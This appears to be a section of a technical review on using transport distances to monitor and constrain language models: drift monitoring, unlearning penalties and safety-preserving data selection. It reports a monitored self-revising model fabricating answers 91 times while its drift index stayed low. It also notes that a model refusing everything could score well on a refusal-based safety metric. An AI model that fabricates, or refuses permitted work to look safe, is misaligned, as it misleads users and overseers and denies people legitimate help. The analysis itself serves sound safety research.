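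### Distances as monitors and constraints

Researchers use transport distances to monitor models and to constrain their training. They have usually tested whether the complete method works, and less often whether the distance itself measures what they want it to.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, monitor a model that repeatedly critiques and revises its own work. Their Goal Drift Index combines four measures of how much its responses have changed:

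| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Meaning, from the angle between response embeddings | 0.38 |
| Distribution, from W1 between embeddings of recent and original responses | 0.29 |
| Structure, such as length and lists | 0.21 |
| Vocabulary, from the Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.12 |

The process stops if the index exceeds a threshold, which was 0.44 in the experiments. The researchers set the weights and threshold using people's judgments of which responses had drifted, across 54 observations from 18 tasks. They calibrated the index as a whole, so it is unclear whether the W1 component improves it. Its weight of 0.29 doesn't show that it does, because a component's weight depends partly on the units it is measured in.

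In the main experiment of 189 tasks, the average index was between 0.32 and 0.35 for coding, mathematics and truthfulness. The model broke none of the researchers' rules on the coding and math tasks. It broke them 170 times on the truthfulness tasks, including 91 cases of fabrication, although the average index was only slightly higher for those tasks. Low drift therefore did not guarantee truthful answers. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that the index may miss problems that the original model already had.

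The evidence is better for the distance that Cheng and colleagues use in unlearning. To stop the losses on forgotten examples from splitting into very low and very high values, they penalize the squared W2 between the distributions of losses before and during the second stage. With the penalty, the distribution stayed close to its earlier shape and the method avoided very low losses. This comparison directly tests whether the W2 penalty prevents the split. It doesn't show that a larger W2 means better or worse forgetting, since the penalty discourages increases in loss as well as decreases.

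Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024), in *OPT-OUT*, apply a transport distance to a model's weights instead of its behavior. They try to make a language model forget everything about a chosen subject, such as a person, while remembering related subjects. They penalize the sliced Wasserstein distance between the model's current and original weights. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding the penalty raised the forgetting score from 82.6 to 87.8 and left the score for retained knowledge unchanged at 46.6.

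The penalty helped in this comparison, but that doesn't make the distance a good measure of changes in behavior. The distance treats the weights as an unordered collection, so swapping two weights leaves it at zero even if the model's responses change.

Wasserstein distances can also help choose training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, address the problem that fine-tuning on a customer's data can weaken a model's safety, even when the data looks harmless. Their method, Safety Optimal Transport, gives each training example a weight, which turns the dataset into a distribution. It then chooses the weights that minimize

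(1 − λ) × transport distance to a safe set − λ × transport distance to a harmful set

The safe set can be a few dozen checked examples of the customer's task, and the harmful set comes from public data. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the harmful set matters. The ground cost is the cosine distance between the original safety-trained model's representations of the examples. Because the transport plan has to reach every example in the safe set, giving all the weight to one very safe example would usually make the distance to that set large. Wang and colleagues fine-tune only on the examples with the largest weights, and the weights also set how much each example counts in training.

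The resulting models had a better balance of safety and task performance than models trained with competing methods. This supports using the method to select data. However, the method measures distances between datasets, so the experiments don't show whether a distance between two models would indicate safety.

Using two reference sets could still help measure safety training, because it gives the result a direction. An evaluator could take a model's W1 distance to a set of safe responses and subtract its W1 distance to a set of harmful ones. If the difference falls during training, the model's responses have moved toward the safe set relative to the harmful one. By the triangle inequality, the difference can change by at most twice the W1 distance between the original and trained models, so a large change requires a large shift. The result would depend heavily on which responses the evaluator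 chose. If the safe set contained only short refusals, for example, a model that learned to refuse everything would look better than one that gave careful partial answers.
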